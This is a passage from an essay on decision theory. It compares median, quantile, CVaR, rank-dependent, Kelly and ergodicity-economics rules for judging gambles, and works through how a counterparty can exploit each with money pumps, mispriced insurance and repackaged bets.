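The counterparty can't increase this by offering more bets of the same kind. Suppose each bet pays g and has a probability p of costing L. If the agent accepts k bets, the mean number of losses is kp, and the median number, j, is more than kp − 1. The agent accepts only if the median total, kg − jL, is at least zero. Its expected loss over the whole series, kpL − kg, is therefore at most (kp − j)L, which is less than L, the size of one loss. For independent bets like these, the mean and median numbers of losses differ by at most the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. So if each loss is $1,000, the agent's expected loss is at most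 about $693, however many bets the counterparty offers.

The same arithmetic makes the agent refuse good bets when it is offered too few of them. If it is offered 68 independent tickets that each cost $1 and have a 1% chance of paying $1,000, it refuses them all and gives up $612 on average. If it is offered 69, it buys them all, because its chance of winning at least once exceeds one half. Armstrong accepts that the agent will also pay Pascal's muggers if it meets enough independent ones. With Bostrom's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, that would take about 7 quadrillion muggers.

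### How a counterparty gets past the limit

The counterparty designs the bets, and it has no reason to keep them independent or small. Suppose all 1,000 bets depend on the same draw. The agent then has a 99% chance of making $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $999,000. The median outcome is $1,000, so it accepts every bet, and its expected loss is again $9,000. Because the bets all win or lose together, gains on some can't offset losses on others, and the standard deviation grows as fast as the mean.

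The counterparty could also spread the 1,000 bets over 68 independent draws instead of putting them all on one. The agent would still accept them all, since the chance that every draw goes well is 50.5%.

A counterparty can exploit the agent by raising the stakes, even if the bets stay independent. A limit equal to one loss doesn't protect the agent when the counterparty chooses the size of the loss. If each bet pays $1,000 and has a 1% chance of costing $1 million, the agent again accepts 68 bets, with an expected loss of $612,000.

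The stakes can also rise during the series. Suppose the first bet pays $1 against a 1% chance of losing $1,000, and each later bet doubles both amounts from the one before. The agent accepts the first 20 because it has an 82% chance of avoiding any loss and making just over $1 million. Its expected loss is about $9.4 million, compared with $180 for 20 bets at the original stakes. With these rising stakes, more bets don't bring the median closer to the mean, because the last bet is always larger than all the earlier ones combined.

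Payoffs with very heavy tails cause a similar problem. In the discussion of *Median utility rather than mean?*, a reader called Lumifer objected that Armstrong's argument needs a finite standard deviation. The Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails, does not have one. The average of a million independent draws from it is spread as widely as a single draw. Armstrong replied that the Cauchy distribution is a poor example for anyone defending the mean, because it has no mean, whereas its median is where one would expect.

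This is a fair reply about the Cauchy distribution, but a counterparty can use payoffs that do have a mean. Suppose the counterparty pays the agent $20 per game to run the St Petersburg game, modified to pay nothing if the first 40 flips are all tails. The agent pays out $40 per game on average, because each of the 40 possible prizes adds a dollar to the mean. But more than three quarters of that comes from prizes that each turn up less than once in a thousand games. The median total payout for 1,000 games is well below the $20,000 that the agent receives, so it agrees to run them all, at an expected loss of $20,000. The median payout per game rises by only about a dollar each time the number of games doubles.

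Finally, the counterparty can wait until the agent starts a new count. An agent that totals its outcomes separately for each day will accept 68 of the original $1 bets every day and lose $18,360 in expectation over 30 days.

An agent that recalculates after every result is worse off still, even if it includes its past winnings and losses in the total. Money it has already won or lost adds the same amount to every possible total, so it can't change which option has the best median. After each bet, the agent finds that the best number of further bets is 68, so it accepts the next one, and it continues until it has accepted all 1,000. To stop at 68, it has to remember how many bets it has taken and keep to the number it chose at the start.

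### One bet or a lifetime of them

Economists have long asked whether to judge repeated bets one at a time or all together. Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, recalled offering some colleagues a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets because he was "virtually sure" to come out ahead. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of losing money over all 100 bets at about 1 in 2,300.

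Like Samuelson's colleague, an agent that chooses by median outcome would reject one toss, which has a median of minus $100, and accept 100 tosses, which have a median of $5,000. But it would also accept two tosses, which have a median of $100, and the colleague would not.

Samuelson called the colleague's reasoning a fallacy. He proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to must also refuse the series. Stefánsson explains the argument by working backwards from the last toss. Whatever happens in the first 99 tosses, the colleague would refuse the hundredth. The ninety-ninth is then the last toss he would consider, so he would refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

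The argument needs another principle to turn this into a conclusion about the package. Stefánsson calls it Event-Wise Dominance, and it is close to the condition in Armstrong's result on weak pumps. Under this principle, if you prefer one option to another given each possible event, you must prefer it overall. Stefánsson thinks that anyone who rejects expected utility because of how it treats risk should reject this principle too, and median choosers do violate it. After any result of the first 99 tosses, a median chooser would refuse one more. But before any tosses, it prefers a package of 100, with a median of $5,000, to a package of 99, with a median of $4,800.

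The result therefore depends on whether the agent commits to the whole package or can stop along the way. A median chooser with foresight that could stop at any point would refuse the first toss, for the reasons in the backward argument, and give up an expected $5,000. Reconsidering makes the agent accept no bets here, whereas it made the agent accept too many of the $1 bets.

Samuelson also objected that the colleague considered only how likely he was to lose and ignored how much he could lose, which rises from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson thought the colleague should instead have asked to split the single bet into 100 tosses at $2 against $1. Splitting the bet reduces its risk, whereas taking 100 full-sized bets adds more risk.

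The colleague's reason was that he was almost sure to come out ahead, which may suggest a rule of always picking the option more likely to leave you better off. Samuelson showed that this rule violates transitivity. Suppose X has a 51% chance of gaining $1 and otherwise loses $100, Y is doing nothing, and Z has a 51% chance of losing $1 and otherwise gains $100. X will probably turn out better than Y, and Y better than Z. But if X and Z are independent, X beats Z only when X gains $1 and Z loses $1, which has a 26% chance, so Z will probably turn out better than X. The medians are $1 for X, $0 for Y and minus $1 for Z, so someone who picks the option with the highest median can agree with the colleague about the 100 tosses without having cyclic preferences.

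If an agent's decision rule violates Event-Wise Dominance, whether it accepts a bet can depend on whether it judges the bet alone or together with everything else it will face in its life. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that, on common assumptions about dynamic choice, rational agents should judge each bet in this lifelong context. She criticises Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that gives extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. An agent that applies this rule to its lifetime of choices as a whole chooses approximately as an expected utility maximiser would, so Thoma concludes that the rule is not a real alternative to maximising expected utility.

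Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, makes a related argument about moral choices but considers a wider range of decisions together, including dissimilar ones and those made by other people. In one of Zhao's examples, a disease has infected 1,000 people, and an official must choose between a treatment that will save exactly 400 and one that has a 50% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. A median chooser facing this once would save the 400. Over 100 independent outbreaks, though, the risky treatment saves a median of 50,000 lives, against 40,000 for the safe one, and has only a 2.8% chance of doing worse. Zhao argues that all but extraordinarily risk-averse people would prefer the policy with the higher expected value once they consider a long enough series.

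Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, accepts that over a long series of bets, risk-averse rules tend to favour the options with the higher mean, but finds many exceptions, including options with equal means, unusually high stakes, some kinds of risk aversion and decisions near the end of a life. The long-run argument also depends on resolute choice, which means carrying out the plan that looked best at the start, even if the agent later prefers to abandon it. Wilkinson's theorems are about expected utility and Buchak's rule, not medians, but close calls are also a problem for an agent that chooses by median.

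In Wilkinson's own example, one charity will certainly cure one person of blindness, while another has a 1% chance of curing 101. The second cures 1% more people on average. A median chooser that had to pick the same charity every time would choose the first for a single donation, the second for 69, the first for 120, and the second again for 168. The second stays ahead only after about 6,700 donations, so someone who expects to make a few dozen could not rely on convergence here.

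### Seat belts and house insurance

Armstrong himself raised the most obvious everyday objection. Suppose each car journey without a seat belt carries a one-in-a-million chance of death, and the agent will make 400,000 journeys. If it never wears a seat belt, it has about a 33% chance of dying in a car. Since this is below 50%, the median outcome is that it survives and avoids the minor nuisance of seat belts, so it never wears one.

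Armstrong answers that people face many other small risks of death, such as crossing the road without looking, and should count them all together. If a life contains 3 million such choices, an agent that took no precautions would have a 95% chance of dying from one of them. An agent that counts the risks together therefore takes precautions in about 2.3 million cases and skips them in the rest. Armstrong admits that this agent still has a just under 50% chance of dying.

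To bring that down, he adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury to each skipped precaution. The agent can now skip only about 6,900 precautions before it is more likely than not to suffer an injury, and the chance of death from skipping that many is about 0.7%.

Alex Mennen replied in the discussion of the essay that this works only if avoiding injuries is also an efficient way of avoiding death. Suppose instead that some precautions prevent only deaths and others prevent only cuts and bruises, and that removing a percentage point of either risk takes the same resources. The agent then has to keep its total chance of harm below one half, but it is indifferent between a 49% chance of death and a 49% chance of a light injury, as long as the other 51% of outcomes are the same. Mennen seems right. Armstrong's model makes the agent careful about death only because it assumes that the same precautions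 prevent both death and injury.

Mennen's other example is house insurance. If losing the house puts the agent in the worse half of its possible outcomes with or without a payout, insurance can't raise its median, and the premium lowers it. Mennen concluded that insurance is worth nothing to a median chooser. Armstrong replied that this again judges one decision in isolation, and that the agent should consider it along with all its other financial decisions. He argued that the more decisions there are, the more likely it is that an outcome that doesn't affect the median of one decision will affect the median of all of them combined.

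Mennen conceded part of this. If the agent is very unsure how well its life will go, even an unlikely loss can shift its median. Suppose its lifetime wealth before any fire losses is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $2 million, and it faces an independent 1% chance of a fire that costs $300,000. The fire risk lowers the median from $1 million to $997,000, so the agent would pay up to $3,000 for insurance, which is the average cost of the fire risk. Armstrong is therefore right that insurance can be worth something to a median chooser, but this agent still wouldn't buy a policy from an insurer that charges more than the average cost of claims, as insurers generally must to cover their expenses.

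Mennen kept a narrower objection, that the agent undervalues protection against losses that are large compared with its other uncertainty. If the risk is a 1% chance of a $50 million lawsuit instead of the fire, the median falls only to about $989,900, and a $500 million lawsuit would lower it no further. The agent would therefore pay at most about $10,100 for cover worth $500,000 on average.

A counterparty can exploit this by asking the agent to sell insurance instead of buying it. The agent would accept $11,000 to take on someone else's 1% risk of losing $50 million, an expected loss of $489,000. The main limit on what the counterparty can collect is how much the agent can pay.

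Mennen also pointed out that some decisions affect only outcomes that are already very good or very bad. Suppose the agent has accepted 68 of the $1 bets. The counterparty offers it one more cent in return for a promise to pay an extra $10,000 if it loses any of the 68. The agent's median rises from $68 to $68.01, so it agrees, at an expected cost of about $4,950. Judging all the bets together doesn't help, because the policy that includes this promise has the higher median.

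Mennen asked why an agent should not just use the mean, if the defence of the median is that the two usually agree. Armstrong answered that they differ in rare and extreme cases, such as Pascal's mugging. He also suggested having the agent count imagined decisions along with real ones, so that rare disasters would carry more weight. But an agent that imagines enough independent muggings will pay the mugger, and so loses the advantage Armstrong wanted to keep. Without the imagined decisions, the agent ignores outcomes that are too unlikely to affect its median. It therefore refuses the mugger, but it also sells $50 million of cover for $11,000.

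## Other ways to score a gamble, and the trades each one loses on

Instead of the median, an agent can score a gamble by a lower percentile, average several percentiles, or subtract a penalty for spread. These rules fix some of the median's faults, but each still ignores some outcomes or gives too much weight to others, and a counterparty who knows the rule can set prices to exploit this.

### The worst tenth

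An agent that ranks gambles by their 10% quantile tolerates a risk of disaster only if its probability is below 10%. Suppose someone offers it the bets from the last section, which each pay $1 and carry a 1% chance of costing $1,000. It accepts 10 of them, while a median chooser accepts 68. Its expected loss is $90, compared with $612 for the median chooser.

An agent that scores a gamble by its 10% quantile still ignores the size of unlikely losses. For a fee of $1, it will take on a 9% chance of losing $1 million, at an expected loss of $89,999. It also ignores most possible gains. A ticket with an 89% chance of $1 million pays nothing 11% of the time, so its 10% quantile is $0 and the agent will sell it for a cent. The median chooser would value the same ticket at $1 million.

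Rostek warns that quantile maximisers have no preference for diversification. In some cases they will even pay to avoid it. Suppose an agent that maximises the 10% quantile has $100 to lend, and each borrower has a 94% chance of repaying with 10% interest and otherwise repays nothing. Lending everything to one borrower has a 10% quantile of $110. If the agent splits the money equally between two independent borrowers, the chance of at least one default is 11.6%, so the quantile falls to $55. An agent that has already split its money would therefore pay almost $55 to move it all to one borrower. The move leaves the average repayment at $103.40 but raises the chance of losing everything from 0.36% to 6%.

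An agent that can only rank outcomes has few alternatives to quantiles. Rostek cites a theorem by Christopher Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only rules that depend just on the ranking of outcomes and never prefer a gamble with a lower chance of reaching each level of success.

If outcomes are amounts of money, the agent can instead average the worst 10% of them. Finance calls this average conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

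CVaR₀.₁(L) = (1/0.1) ∫₀^0.1 Q_t(L) dt.

This rule takes account of how bad the bad outcomes are. It values the split loans at about $53 and the single loan at $44, so an agent using it would diversify. It also never values a gamble above its mean, so an agent with no other risks would refuse to accept $1 for taking on the 9% chance of losing $1 million.

But it still sells the 89% chance of $1 million for a cent, because the worst 10% of outcomes all pay nothing. It also overpays for insurance. If the agent has a 0.5% chance of losing $1 million, that loss makes up a twentieth of the worst 10% of outcomes, so the agent values the risk at minus $50,000. It would pay up to $50,000 for insurance that pays out $5,000 on average.

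### Between the median and the mean

In the discussion of *Median utility rather than mean?*, a reader called Houshalter proposed a rule that can be tuned to lie anywhere between the median and the mean. Imagine drawing n independent outcomes from a gamble and averaging them. That average is itself uncertain, and the agent scores the gamble by its median:

M_n(L) = median of (X₁ + … + X_n)/n.

With n = 1 this is the ordinary median, and as n grows it approaches the mean, if the gamble has one. The agent judges every gamble as if it were about to face n independent copies of that gamble.

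Houshalter said that setting n = 100 would mean roughly ignoring anything with less than a 1% chance of happening. The threshold is closer to 0.69%. An event with probability p below that is more likely than not to be absent from 100 draws, because (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ is above one half.

A counterparty who knows n can design risks that fall just under the threshold. With n = 100, the agent will accept $1 to take on a 0.6% chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $5,999. The agent overreacts to risks just above the threshold. At a probability of 0.7%, the median number of losses in 100 draws is one, so the agent values the risk at minus $10,000. It would pay almost $10,000 to reduce the probability from 0.7% to 0.69%, which lowers the expected loss by $100.

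Armstrong's *Mean of quantiles* (2015) offers a simpler compromise, which Houshalter came to prefer. It averages the quantiles at n − 1 evenly spaced levels:

MQ_n(L) = [Q_{1/n}(L) + Q_{2/n}(L) + … + Q_{(n−1)/n}(L)] / (n − 1).

With n = 2 this is the median, and with n = 4 it is the average of the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. Armstrong suspected it would approach the mean as n grew. A reader, gjm, confirmed this by pointing out that the sum approximates the integral of the quantiles from 0 to 1, which equals the mean if the mean exists.

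For a fixed n, the rule ignores outcomes below the lowest quantile in the sum and above the highest. With n = 4, the agent accepts $1 to take on a 24% chance of losing $1 million. With n = 100, it sells a 1% chance of winning $1 million for a cent. A larger n shrinks these gaps but brings back the problem that led people to look for alternatives to the mean. Armstrong notes that an agent following the rule pays Pascal's mugger if n is large enough. At Bostrom's odds, n would have to exceed 10 quadrillion.

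A reader called Lumifer objected to both proposals by asking what would make one compromise, such as a particular choice of n, better than another. Houshalter's answer, developed in *Against Expected Utility*, is that nothing objective does. On this view, an agent has a utility function over outcomes and a separate, equally subjective function over probability distributions, and any choice of the second is consistent if the agent uses it to select a whole policy. That may be right about consistency, but choosing a whole policy would not stop the agent from making the trades above, because it accepts each of them in a single decision.

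### A penalty for spread

The economist Maurice Allais thought that people care about the dispersion of a gamble as well as its average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed adding a term to expected utility that depends on the standard deviation and on the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The simplest rule of this kind subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, for example half of it:

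V(L) = μ − σ/2.

Scoring a gamble by its mean minus half its standard deviation can lead to a sure loss in a single trade. Suppose the agent is given a ticket with a 5% chance of $10. The mean is 50 cents and the standard deviation is about $2.18, so the ticket's score is 0.50 − 1.09, or minus 59 cents. The agent will pay 58 cents to get rid of it. Keeping the ticket could never have cost the agent anything, so the agent is worse off whether or not the ticket would have won.

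The same thing happens with any free ticket whose chance of winning is below 20%, because half the standard deviation then exceeds the mean. The larger the prize, the more the agent would pay to get rid of the ticket. With a 5% chance of $10 million, it would pay about $590,000.

None of the quantile-based rules has this problem, because improving some of a gamble's outcomes can't lower any of its quantiles. It can, however, raise the standard deviation by more than enough to cancel the higher mean.

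Judging gambles together helps somewhat. Five independent tickets like this one have a mean of $2.50 and a standard deviation of about $4.87, so the set scores 6 cents and the agent keeps it. If it judges the tickets one at a time, it pays $2.90 to get rid of all five.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

Rank-dependent theories penalise risk without this defect. John Quiggin introduced one in 1982, and Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which came up in the last section, generalises it. Order the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to x_n. The score is

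REU(L) = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(outcome ≥ x_i)) × [u(x_i) − u(x_{i−1})], summing from i = 2 to n.

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since it is certain to get at least that much. It then adds each improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. The function never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements that it is unlikely to get.

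Take the lottery from the first section, with a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. The agent is certain of at least $100, has a 50% chance of at least $200, and has a 30% chance of $300. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, the score is

100 + 0.5² × 100 + 0.3² × 100 = 134.

The mean is $180, so a counterparty can buy the lottery for $135 and make $45 on average.

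Buchak's theory separates two reasons for caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. The first can't tolerate more than one cup. The second would enjoy every cup equally but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a large possible gain. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by giving the second cup less utility than the first. In Buchak's theory, the utility function u represents the first drinker's reason and the risk function r represents the second's.

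The separation also avoids an awkward result that Matthew Rabin proved about expected utility. If an expected-utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, it must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all. The agent with r(p) = p² also refuses the smaller bet, but it accepts the larger one if it could gain more than $3,000.

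Several of the earlier rules are special cases of the formula. For a quantile at level t, r jumps from 0 to 1 when p exceeds 1 − t. For the average of the worst 10%, r stays at 0 until p reaches 0.9 and then rises in a straight line to 1. For the mean of quantiles, r rises in steps. Wherever r is flat, changing p does not change the score, so a counterparty can buy that part of the gamble for almost nothing.

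The table gives the score of two gambles under each rule, with utility equal to money and rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Rule | 89% chance of winning $1 million | 0.5% chance of losing $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $890,000 | −$5,000 |
| Median | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 10% quantile | $0 | $0 |
| Average of the worst 10% | $0 | −$50,000 |
| Median of 100-sample means | $890,000 | $0 |
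| Mean of quantiles, n = 100 | $889,000 | $0 |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | $734,000 | −$40,000 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | $792,000 | −$10,000 |

If a rule scores the winning ticket below its mean, a counterparty can buy the ticket from the agent and profit on average. If a rule scores the possible loss at $0, the counterparty can pay the agent a dollar to take on the risk. If the score is below minus $5,000, the counterparty can sell the agent overpriced insurance. A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser will also sell below the mean and overpay for insurance, so these trades alone don't show that a rule is defective.

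### The Allais choices

Rank-dependent theories also allow a pattern of choices that expected utility rules out. In 1953 Allais asked people to choose between two gambles:

- L₁: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing
- L₂: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing

He then offered a separate choice:

- L₃: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing
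- L₄: $1 million for certain

Most people prefer L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. Suppose $0 has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1, and $5 million has utility v. Preferring L₁ to L₂ then requires 0.10v > 0.11, but preferring L₄ to L₃ requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, so 0.10v < 0.11.

With r(p) = p², an agent can have both preferences. L₁ scores 0.01v against 0.0121 for L₂, so the agent prefers L₁ if v is above 1.21. L₃ scores 0.9801 + 0.01(v − 1) against 1 for L₄, so the agent prefers L₄ if v is below 2.99. An agent for which $5 million is twice as good as $1 million therefore makes the same choices as most people. Raising the chance of winning from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to r(p), over nine times as much as raising it from 10% to 11%.

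Yudkowsky's switch trick works on this agent if the counterparty runs L₃ in two stages. A draw first pays $1 million with 89% probability, and if it fails, the agent gets a ticket with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, the counterparty offers to replace the ticket with a guaranteed $1 million for a small fee. The agent pays because this turns L₃ into L₄, which the agent prefers. If the draw then fails, the ticket scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the guaranteed million scores 1, so the agent pays another fee to get the ticket back. Like the median chooser, it is certain to lose money here unless it uses foresight.

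A common defence of the Allais choices as rational is that missing out on a sure million feels much worse than losing a long shot, so the two ways of getting nothing are different outcomes. Elliott Thornley made this point in the discussion of *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay that argues for dropping the axiom. If Thornley is right, the choices don't violate independence. The author replied that independence would then rule out nothing, since one can always explain away an apparent violation by describing the outcomes in more detail.

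The two-stage game offers a partial answer, because it can distinguish regret from a real violation. Suppose a person maximises expected utility and prefers L₄ only because they would regret giving up a sure million and getting nothing. After a failed draw, trading a sure million for a gamble would risk the same regret, so they would keep the million and never pay the second fee.

The essay defends the choices differently, arguing that a sensible agent looks at its total exposure to risk and can take a riskier option if the other branch of the gamble provides a large safety net. One reader objected that the Allais choices show the opposite pattern. Most people choose the safer option when the shared 89% branch pays $1 million and the riskier one when it pays nothing.

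### The Kelly rule is expected utility

Gamblers and investors often use the Kelly rule, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. If a bet wins b dollars for every dollar staked with probability p, and otherwise loses the stake, the rule stakes this fraction of the agent's wealth:

f = [p(b + 1) − 1] / b.

A reader of *Against Expected Utility* suggested the rule as a response to Pascal's mugging. Suppose an agent with $10 has a 1 in 90,000 chance of winning 100,000 times its stake. The bet has a positive expected profit, but under the rule the agent would stake only about a thousandth of a cent. If the minimum stake is $1, the agent declines.

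*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a game to show why people adopt such a rule. The player starts with 100, and in each round a fair coin adds 50% to the amount staked or removes 40% of it. Staking everything gains 5% per round on average. But a win followed by a loss turns 100 into 90, and after two rounds only a quarter of players are ahead. In the paper, agents trained on the game with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to do better than staking everything but still ended with less than they started with.

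The Kelly rule stakes a quarter of the player's wealth in each round. Over 100 rounds, starting with $100, the results are:

| Share of wealth staked | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $13,150 | $0.52 |
| A quarter | $346 | $186 |
| Nothing | $100 | $100 |

If a median chooser had to pick in advance one share of its money to stake in all 100 rounds, it would also pick a quarter. The median result is 50 wins and 50 losses, and staking a quarter gives the most money in that case.

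The Kelly rule maximises expected utility, even though it gives up so much mean wealth. It scores a gamble as p₁ ln(w₁) + … + p_n ln(w_n), where w₁ to w_n are the possible levels of wealth. This is the expected-utility formula with the logarithm as the utility function. A Kelly bettor therefore satisfies independence and will not pay to swap two tickets before a draw and then pay again to swap them back.

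In games like this one, it also makes no difference whether the bettor judges the bets one at a time or all together. Each round multiplies wealth by some factor, so the logarithm of final wealth is a sum with one term per round. Maximising the average value of each term therefore maximises the average value of the sum.

A counterparty can still buy risk from a Kelly bettor at a discount. A bettor committed to one round with its whole $100 will end up with $150 or $60, an average of $105, but it would accept $95 to get out. This is ordinary risk aversion, and the counterparty has to bear the risk to earn the $10 on average.

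### The dispute over ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues began a research programme, ergodicity economics, that draws a more radical conclusion from games like this. A quantity is ergodic if its average over a long time for one agent equals its average over all possible outcomes. In the coin game, the growth rate of wealth in dollars isn't ergodic, but the growth rate of its logarithm is. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) proposes judging gambles by growth over time, which it says requires no utility function. Under this proposal, the agent should average logarithms if gains multiply and dollars if they add. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) accordingly includes a duration in the definition of a gamble.

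Economists have mostly been unpersuaded. Matt Ford, a researcher at Oxford, objects that work in this programme often treats expected utility as if it applied only to static problems, when it also covers sequences of decisions. In *Expected Growth Criterion*, Lawson (2022) describes an older dispute behind this one, in which some writers claimed that the logarithm was the only rational utility function and Samuelson strongly rejected the claim. Lawson also concedes that the theory relies on what happens as time goes to infinity, while lives are finite.

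Exploitability here depends on whether ergodicity economics violates independence. Lawson gives the theory an axiom called independence, but it applies to mixtures of wealth paths. It says that if you prefer asset A to asset B, you must also prefer a portfolio of A and C to one of B and C. The usual axiom applies to gambles that yield either A or C, so Lawson's result doesn't settle the question.

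*On The Independence Axiom* argues that the theory does violate the independence axiom. The agent averages logarithms in one environment and dollars in another, so its preference between A and B can depend on a third component, C, that both share. Several readers disputed this. One argued that the agent has a fixed goal, long-run growth, and that only the best way to reach it changes with the environment. Someone who maximised the expected logarithm of final wealth would make the same choices while satisfying independence.

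The essay's author replied that the two agents differ when gains add to wealth rather than multiply it, because the ergodicity agent then ignores risk while the logarithmic agent stays cautious. The reader answered that the difference is negligible when bets are small compared with wealth, and that when bets are large, ignoring risk could ruin the agent, which would work against its goal of growth.

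Another reader thought the theory violates completeness instead. It measures an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1 in dollars, but measures a bet that multiplies wealth as a growth rate, and has no common scale for comparing them. A third reader asked what the agent should do if it doesn't yet know whether its future bets will add to its wealth or multiply it.

The critics seem right about repeated bets that multiply wealth, where the theory matches the Kelly rule and satisfies independence. But if the agent changes its measure within a single package of gambles, as the essay says it does, it violates independence and can be exploited.

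For example, suppose there is a 50% chance of C, which adds to wealth, and otherwise the agent gets either $100 or a coin flip between $150 and $60. If the possibility of C makes the agent average dollars, it prefers the flip, which is worth $105, and will pay $2 to exchange the $100 for it. If C then doesn't happen and the agent goes back to averaging logarithms, the flip is worth about $95, so it pays another $2 to get the $100 back. The essay's answer is that the agent would keep to its original plan and refuse the second trade.

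## Planning over time with medians and quantiles

To keep to its original plan, an agent must first work out which plan is best. The usual method is dynamic programming, which starts with the last choice and works backwards. At each step, the agent replaces everything that comes later with one number, the value of the best continuation, so it only has to solve one step at a time.

### Why working backwards fails

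Dynamic programming works for the mean because the average of the averages is the overall average (the law of iterated expectations). No such law holds for quantiles, as an example in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior* (de Castro and Galvao, 2018) shows. Suppose a draw pays $1, $2, $3 or $4 with equal probability, and the agent ranks gambles by their 60% quantile, which here is $3. If the agent first learns whether the payoff is in the lower or upper pair, the quantile is $2 for the lower pair and $4 for the upper pair. The 60% quantile of an even chance of $2 or $4 is $4, so evaluating the same draw in two steps gives $4 instead of $3.

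Working backwards can lead a median chooser to the wrong plan. In the $10 example, the agent has a 40% chance of winning $10. If it doesn't win, ticket A gives it a sure $1, while ticket B gives it another 40% chance of $10. An agent that works backwards first considers the case where it doesn't win. Ticket A has the better median there, so the agent discards B and plans to hold A, which has an overall median of $1. But holding B throughout has an overall median of $10.

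Even if the agent finds the plan with B, it will want to abandon that plan after a failed draw. Economists call such an objective time-inconsistent, because the plan that is best now may not be best later. An agent that recomputes its best plan at every step is the naive agent that paid to swap its tickets and then paid to swap them back.

### Nested quantiles

The economists Luciano de Castro and Antonio Galvao avoid the problem by changing what the agent maximises. At each period, their agent takes a quantile of the next period's value instead of a quantile of the final total:

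V_t = u_t + β Q[V_{t+1}].

Here u_t is the utility received in period t, β is a discount factor for later periods, and Q is the agent's chosen quantile, given what it knows at time t. Over several periods, the formula takes quantiles of quantiles, which are called nested quantiles.

This objective is defined so that dynamic programming works on it. De Castro and Galvao proved that an agent with this objective is dynamically consistent, meaning that its later choices match its earlier plan. *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (de Castro, Galvao and Nunes, 2025) extends the theory to a wider range of problems, including one about a job seeker who may lose a new job at random. Under fairly mild conditions, the dynamic programming equation has exactly one bounded, continuous solution, which a computer can find by starting from a guess and applying the equation repeatedly.

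In the $10 example, an agent using nested medians values A at $1 and B at $0 after a failed draw. Since the draw fails 60% of the time, these are also its values before the draw. It prefers A both times, so a counterparty can't charge it for swapping to B and back. De Castro and Galvao conclude that nobody can use a money pump against such an agent.

The proof assumes a fixed schedule for when the agent learns things. A counterparty that can change this schedule has a new way to make money.

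### The repackaging pump

Together, the draw and ticket B give the agent a 64% chance of $10. If a single draw settled the matter, the median would be $10. Split into a 40% chance now and, failing that, a 40% chance later, the same prospect has a nested value of $0. The counterparty makes two offers:

1. It buys the draw and the ticket for 10 cents. The agent accepts, because it values them at nothing.
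2. For $9, it sells the agent a promise to pay $10 if either draw succeeds, and it will announce only the final result. The agent values this promise at $10 and accepts.

The agent again has a 64% chance of $10, on the same two draws, but it has taken a sure loss of $8.90. The counterparty takes no risk, because it collects $10 from the original draws whenever it has to pay out.

Foresight doesn't help. An agent that knows about both offers can see that it will end up with the promise and $8.90 less money, but it values that outcome at $1.10 and what it has now at $0.

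The agent pays $8.90 and in return only avoids hearing the result of the first draw. A defender could say that the agent has bought something it values, because economists allow for people who care about when they learn things, and de Castro and Galvao accept that timing matters in their model. But the agent has no decision to make between the two draws, so hearing the first result could not have affected what it won. It also could have avoided hearing the result for free by not looking.

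The pump therefore works only if trading is the agent's only way to avoid hearing the first result. If the draws are public, the counterparty can't hide the result, but it can sell a 64% chance on a separate draw instead. The counterparty still makes $8.90 on average and can lose at most $1.10.

More stages make the mispricing worse. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if any of ten draws succeeds, each with a 40% chance, and the agent learns each result as it comes. The ticket has a 99.4% chance of paying, but its nested median is $0, so the agent will sell it for 10 cents. Suppose instead that the ticket pays $10 only if all ten draws succeed, each with a 60% chance. Its chance of paying is 0.6%, but its nested median is $10, so the agent will pay $9 for it, though its average payout is 6 cents.

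Nesting also removes the protection that comes from judging many bets together. If the results of independent bets arrive one at a time, the nested median of their total is the sum of their medians. Offered 1,000 of the bets that pay $1 and carry a 1% chance of costing $1,000, the agent accepts them all, and its expected loss is $9,000. If all the results arrived at once, it would accept only 68.

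Could a different rule avoid both problems? A theorem that Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved in 2009 rules out most candidates. *Conditional generalized quantiles based on expected utility model* (2023) applies it to a broad family of quantile-like rules. The theorem covers rules that depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes and whose score rises by a dollar when every outcome does. Among these, the only ones that give the same answer whether or not the agent nests them are the entropic rules, which score a gamble X as

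−(1/γ) ln E[e^(−γX)].

This is the sure amount that an expected-utility maximiser with an exponential utility function considers exactly as good as X. A median chooser therefore either uses the median of the total, in which case its later choices can conflict with its plan, or nests medians, in which case its valuations depend on when it hears the results.

### Equilibrium between present and future selves

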